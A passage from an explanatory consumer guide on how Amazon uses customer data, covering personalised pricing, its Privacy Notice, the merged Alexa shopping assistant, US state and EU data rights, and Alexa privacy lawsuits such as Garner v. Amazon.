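In an October 2026 interview on the US public radio network NPR, Lindsay Owens, president of the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, discussed how companies use data to change both the products and the prices that customers see (Aslam, Rose and Levitt, 2026, *How personal data is being used to control what customers see*). This general concern about companies is a reason to take the question seriously, but it is not evidence about Amazon's prices.

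No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether Amazon adjusts prices for individual customers. Amazon neither promises not to do this nor admits to it in its explanations of personalised shopping and interest-based ads.

Two people can roughly check whether Amazon individualises prices by opening the same product page at the same moment from different accounts, using the same size, seller and delivery address, and noting any coupon or membership discount. Trying ten products is better than trying one. Matching prices would not prove that Amazon never individualises them, and a difference could come from a random price test. Researchers would need a controlled test, like the one outlined earlier for storage bins, to show that personal data caused the difference.

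Customers have more control over the order in which products appear. Omar can find the $40 blender more easily if he sorts the results by price or asks the assistant for the cheapest product that meets a need he describes.

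## Using legal rights in the United States and the European Union

Amazon's settings let customers remove an entry or turn off some ads. Privacy law can also entitle them to a copy of their data and a formal answer from Amazon. American customers depend mostly on Amazon's terms and the laws of their state. Customers in the European Union can refuse some uses of their data that Americans accept by shopping.

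### What Amazon's Privacy Notice allows

Under Amazon's US Privacy Notice, customers consent to the practices it describes by using Amazon's services. The notice covers the store, apps and devices together, and includes talking to Alexa among the ways customers give Amazon information. Amazon may use this information to identify customers' preferences and personalise their experience with any of these services. Under this wording, Amazon needs no separate agreement before using what customers say to Alexa to recommend products in its store.

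This wording comes from the version of 30 June 2025, which Amazon has since revised. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that monitors companies' terms, lists the revision under 9 August 2026, the day the service detected it. The revised notice is dated 30 June 2026, and a copy captured on 13 September still had that date, according to ConductAtlas' *Right to Manage Product Recommendations* (2026).

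The revision did not introduce permission to combine store and Alexa data. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the text with the December 2025 version and found four added sentences and five changed ones, none of which concerns consent, personalisation or the assistant's shared memory. The most important additions are about AI in general. Amazon now states that it uses data to develop and deploy generative AI, and refers customers to its *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which states that training data may include personal information in some cases. Amazon also added information about how people interact with its ads on other companies' websites and apps.

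The change record's summary, written by a language model, links the AI wording to information from delivery companies. The comparison does not support this link, because the sentences about AI are in a different part of the notice, the one explaining why Amazon uses personal information.

### Whether joining old records breaks Amazon's promise

Amazon promises in the notice to get customers' consent before it materially changes its policies or practices to make them "less protective of customer information collected in the past". It repeats the promise in its *EU-US Data Privacy Framework, UK Extension, and Swiss-US Data Privacy Framework*, a statement about data it transfers from Europe. The sentence did not change between December 2025 and June 2026, though others did.

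Suppose a customer asked an Echo in March 2025 how to sleep with back pain, and in June 2026 the store's assistant recommends a mattress because of that conversation. Rufus and Alexa did not share a memory when the customer asked the question.

The customer could argue that this breaks the promise, because the old separation kept the remark off shopping pages, where other people might see it, and the merger removed that protection. The promise covers practices as well as policies, so Amazon can break it without changing the notice. Amazon could reply that the customer consented by continuing to shop. But if continued use counted as consent, the promise would protect only people who stopped using Amazon.

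Amazon's best defence is that its earlier terms already allowed this use. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), older versions of the notice listed "customizing future shopping for you" as one purpose for storing information. The court also found that Amazon's only limit on which services could benefit from Alexa data was that they had to be its own. Three judges agreed in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2024) that the notice disclosed clearly enough that Amazon would use voice data for targeted advertising. If customers had already accepted ads based on what they told Alexa, it is hard to see why recommendations would need new permission.

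These rulings help Amazon, but neither court considered the promise or the merged assistant, and the appeal ruling is not a binding precedent. The district court's remark was about using Alexa data to improve or develop other services. Training a product search system on many people's recordings is different from showing one person a mattress because of something they said. Even so, the old wording about future shopping is broad, and Amazon would probably have the stronger case in a US court, although the customer has the better argument about what people could reasonably have expected.

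The promise covers only information collected in the past, so it also matters a lot whether the assistant uses conversations from before the merger. To test this, a customer can find a harmless request from early 2026 in their Alexa history about something they never searched for in the store. They can then ask the shopping assistant a question that the old conversation would help it answer. If the answer includes the detail from that conversation, the assistant can probably access older records.

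Suing Amazon over the promise has also become harder. In August 2026, Amazon introduced conditions that send most customers' claims to binding arbitration and prohibit class actions, according to Law360's *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions*. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. A customer with a small loss would normally have to pursue it alone.

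### Requesting a copy, a correction or a deletion

Amazon handles these requests through two pages, **Request Your Personal Information** and **Data Privacy Queries**, or through Customer Service. Amazon's *Additional State-Specific Privacy Disclosures* (2025) gives figures for requests from US customers in 2024:

| Request | Started | Customer did not verify, or cancelled | Processed | Median time |
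|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the data | 944,000 | 465,000 | 479,000 | Less than 1 day |
| Account closure and deletion | 14.9 million | 9.3 million | 5.6 million | About 24 days |
| Correction | None | None | None | None |

Almost half of the requests for a copy of personal data were not fulfilled because the customer cancelled or did not complete verification. It is therefore worth watching for Amazon's verification message after making a request.

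The second row combines deleting data with closing the account. Someone who only wants to remove a conversation or a saved detail should first try the controls for those, and should read each screen before confirming a broader request.

The absence of correction requests does not show that Amazon's data was accurate. Customers could already edit much of their account information, and few may have known they could formally request a correction. The figures also predate About You, which has since shown many people errors they could not see in 2024.

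To find out what Amazon has saved and challenge an error:

1. Take screenshots of About You, and request a copy of the data before deleting anything.
2. Complete the verification and download the files.
3. Search them for each entry in the screenshots, then for the orders, searches and conversations that might explain it.
4. If entries are missing, write to Amazon through **Data Privacy Queries** and ask for all inferences and saved details linked to the account.
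5. If Amazon refuses, use the appeal form that it provides with the refusal.

Customers can correct a wrong entry most quickly in About You. A formal request makes more sense when the error is only in the downloaded files or keeps coming back. Amazon usually keeps a copy of the earlier version when customers update account information, and it may do the same for saved details. A customer who has corrected an intimate or insulting entry can ask Amazon in writing whether it still has the old wording.

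The legal right to make these requests depends on the customer's state. Someone in a state without a general privacy law can still use Amazon's pages, but may have no legal remedy if Amazon leaves something out.

### An inferred detail in California

Suppose Maya, who lives in California, finds "has back pain" in About You. She has no back pain, but she once bought a cushion whose listing mentioned it. California's privacy law gives her rights over her personal information, so the first question is whether a guess about her counts as personal information.

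Amazon lists "inference data, such as information about your purchase preferences" among the kinds of personal information it collects, using categories from California's law. Amazon's example is milder than Maya's entry, but both are inferences. Maya can therefore ask Amazon to provide a copy of the entry, correct it or delete it. The law gives companies 45 days to respond, but they can extend the deadline.

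Maya should also use Improve Your Recommendations to exclude the cushion order, because Amazon says it keeps transaction histories partly to make recommendations more relevant.

California's law also lets Maya opt out of cross-context behavioural advertising, which uses her activity with one business to choose the ads she sees elsewhere. She can do this on Amazon's **Your Ads Privacy Choices** page or by turning on Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that makes the request automatically. Amazon received about 282 million of these opt-outs in 2024, mostly from browsers already sending the signal. Neither method stops the store's own recommendations.

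### The same detail in Washington State

Tom, who lives in Seattle, has the same entry. Washington's My Health My Data Act gives him rights to access and delete "consumer health data". The act's definition includes health information that a company infers from other data, so Tom can argue that it covers "has back pain", which Amazon inferred from data about a cushion.

The examples in Amazon's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Disclosure* (2025) are narrower. They include palm scans, health insurance details, information from injury claims, and allergies that customers save for an emergency service. They do not include shopping preferences or inferred conditions, although Amazon does not rule out other data.

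Amazon's list of uses could help Tom more. It includes delivering orders, handling returns and providing services that customers request, but does not mention recommendations. If "has back pain" is consumer health data, using it to suggest heating pads does not obviously fit any of these uses. Amazon might argue that a customer who asks the assistant for help has requested a personalised service. This argument is more convincing when Tom asks about cushions than when the suggestion appears unprompted on the home page.

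Tom can ask Amazon for a copy of his "consumer health data", using that phrase, and check whether the reply includes the entry. If it is missing, he can appeal and ask Amazon to explain why the entry does not count as consumer health data. Amazon's disclosure also covers Nevada's health-data law, so a customer in Las Vegas can make the same request.

### State laws on profiling

Some states also let people refuse certain kinds of profiling, but these rights do not normally cover product recommendations. The provisions in Colorado and Oregon apply to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether someone gets a loan. Amazon states that it does no profiling of this kind.

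An offensive or revealing suggestion is harder to dismiss because it can cause distress or expose something private. But that harm comes from displaying the information, while the profiling rights depend on the effect of a decision. So Maya and Tom are more likely to succeed by asking Amazon to correct or delete the entry than by objecting to profiling.

### Consent before combining data in the European Union

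European law puts more of the burden on Amazon. In its report of 5 March 2026, Amazon treats two of the four parts of Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) as relevant to personalising its store. Part (b) requires Amazon to get consent before it combines store data with data from another of its services, and part (c) requires consent before it uses store data in another service.

In the volcano story, using the conversation from the kitchen Echo to recommend products in the store would fall under part (b), because it would combine data from two services. Using a store order to personalise Alexa's answers in the kitchen would fall under part (c). This assumes that Alexa on an Echo is a separate service from the store, which seems the natural reading. Amazon could more easily argue that a chat inside the shopping app is part of the store and needs no such consent.

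Amazon asks for consent in a prompt when customers first visit the store or certain other services. They can accept, refuse, or open a second screen with more detailed choices. They can change their choices later on the **Data Use Between Services** page in their account settings. Amazon says that if they do not consent, it will not combine data from other services with store data to personalise what the store displays.

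Amazon wrote this report eight months before it launched Alexa for Shopping in Germany, Austria, Italy and France, and the report uses Prime Video as its example of combined data. Customers in those countries can therefore check whether the page mentions Alexa by name. Someone who refuses to let Amazon combine their data can test that choice by telling an Echo about an unusual product, waiting a day and asking the store's assistant for related ideas.

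**Recommendations from store data alone.** Amazon does not ask customers for consent to profile them based only on what they do in its store. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of several. Amazon relies on another, "legitimate interests", which applies when a company has a good reason to use the data and people's interests and rights do not outweigh that reason.

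Amazon argues that profiling helps customers find relevant products among millions and helps sellers reach them. It considers personalisation without profiling less effective on its own. Amazon concluded in an internal assessment that the overall risks were low. But it says that it does not measure the quantitative impact of profiling, and the public version of its report omits how many people accepted the consent prompt or turned off recommendations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much customers value the profiling that Amazon calls essential.

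**Refusing inferences.** European customers can opt out of all the inferences behind these recommendations on the **Recommendation Preferences** page, though they may still see personalised rows that involve no profiling. If the setting does not cover everything they want to stop, the GDPR also lets them object to profiling based on legitimate interests. Its separate rule on fully automated decisions probably does not help because, much like the laws in Colorado and Oregon, it requires legal or similarly significant effects.

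The 13-month limit on profiles covers Amazon's predictions about new products that might interest a customer. Amazon does not explain in its report whether a new purchase restarts the period. An interest inferred from buying one walking frame for a father might expire, but ordering replacement parts every year might keep it in the customer's profile.

Under the GDPR, inferences about an identifiable person are personal data, so customers anywhere in the EU can ask for a copy of them or have them corrected or deleted. Companies normally have one month to respond. If Amazon's answer is incomplete, customers can complain to their national data protection authority free of charge. Luxembourg's authority leads many of these cases because Amazon's main European companies are there. The United Kingdom has its own data protection law, and the DMA does not apply there.

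### The two regions compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for recommendations from store data | Using Amazon counts as consent | Legitimate interests under the GDPR |
| Joining store data with another Amazon service | No separate consent under the Privacy Notice | Consent under the DMA |
| Where to refuse joined data | No single setting that Amazon describes | Data Use Between Services |
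| Stopping recommendations based on inferences | One item or entry at a time | All at once, in Recommendation Preferences |
| Inferred details as personal data | Yes in California; elsewhere it depends on state law | Yes |
| How long profiles last | As long as Amazon needs them for its stated purposes | No more than 13 months for recommendation profiles |
| Copies, corrections and deletion | Rights depend on the state | Rights apply throughout the EU |
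| If Amazon refuses | Appeal to Amazon; individual arbitration for most claims | Complaint to a data protection authority; court |

### The class action in Washington State

The largest recent case over Alexa recordings is *Garner v. Amazon*, which a group of users brought in 2021. They alleged that Amazon recorded people without a wake word, kept the recordings indefinitely and used them for its own benefit, according to Labaton, a law firm for the plaintiffs. On 7 July 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik allowed people across the United States who had registered an Alexa device to sue as a class under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. He refused to certify classes of people who lived with a device someone else had registered, because they had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy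 suit against Amazon* (2025).

Certification let the registered users sue together but did not mean their allegations were true. On 31 March 2026, the judge dismissed their consumer protection claim. He rejected some allegations and assumed others were true only to decide whether the claim would fail anyway.

| Allegation | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| Amazon hid that Alexa can wake by mistake | Amazon had disclosed it |
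| Amazon hid that it used Alexa data to improve other services | Its disclosures covered Amazon's services generally |
| Amazon kept and reviewed accidental recordings without proper notice | Assumed misleading for part of the period; no finding |
| Amazon did not always delete recordings on request, and kept transcripts | Assumed true; no finding |
| Amazon misled customers about security | The plaintiffs identified no misleading statement |

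The claim failed because the plaintiffs could not link Amazon's deletion practices to any harm they had suffered, so the ruling does not clear those practices. None of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete a recording, and Amazon showed that nobody had reviewed the accidental recordings from their accounts. They also had no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading. Anyone who may later want to complain therefore has good reason to keep screenshots of Amazon's promises and a dated record of every deletion request.

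In the same case, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington reported that a device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wrongly detects it about once in every million checks. This results in two or three accidental recordings a month, or about one in every 100 recordings.

Three people can continue with individual claims under wiretapping laws, which restrict secret recording. All three lived with a device that someone else had registered. Amazon argued that the person who registered the device had also accepted the terms for them. The judge rejected this, reasoning that using a household appliance does not bind someone to the contract under which another person bought it. The ruling helps guests and partners who never agreed to Amazon's terms.

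The claims cover only accidental recordings, because people who deliberately speak to Alexa can expect it to record the request. A fourth plaintiff lost his claim because he had let his wife register a device for both of them. The judge also ruled that, under Washington law, one plaintiff had accepted the risk of accidental recordings after the lawsuit began, because by then she knew about them and kept using Alexa.

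On 15 April, the plaintiffs asked the judge to restore the class claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims*). Amazon opposed the request on 15 May (Law360, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*). No ruling on the request appears to have been made public by December 2026, so the class claim apparently remained dismissed.

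### Other cases, and the merger itself

**Advertising.** The 2022 lawsuit over ads based on Alexa recordings appears to be over, because the appeal court has refused to rehear it, according to MediaPost's *Court Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*. The plaintiffs cited Amazon's public statements that it did not use voice recordings for targeted ads, but they lost on that point because they did not claim to have seen the statements before they sued. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether the statements were deceptive.

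The plaintiffs in an Illinois case about Voice ID allege that Amazon created voiceprints without the written notice and consent that Illinois law requires. Amazon denies this. A judge certified the class on 6 November 2025, and it has roughly 1.2 million members, according to Top Class Actions (2025). Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If Amazon lost and the court counted one negligent violation per person, damages would total about $1.2 billion.

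In March 2026, an appeal court refused to review the certification. A first mediation had failed in February, and the parties scheduled another for 29 October, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), updated on 7 October. As of that update, there was no settlement and class members had nothing to claim. Illinois residents who have used Voice ID can check the court's records for the result of the October mediation.

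**Television and shopping data.** The lawsuit closest to the merger is about Fire TV. Two customers filed it in Washington State on 6 May 2026, a week before Alexa for Shopping launched, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Hit With Video-Privacy Suit Over Fire TV Data Sharing* (2026). They allege that Amazon secretly records what appears on their screens and, according to *Amazon Secretly Spies on Consumers’ Fire TV Viewing Habits*, that it combines this viewing data with shopping data to help advertisers target people. The allegations do not concern conversations with Alexa.

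As of December 2026, there appears to be no public lawsuit or regulatory case about the shared memory of Alexa for Shopping. The 2023 government case over children's recordings dealt with Amazon's earlier conduct. A customer who believes the merged assistant has misused an old conversation would therefore raise a question that no court has answered.
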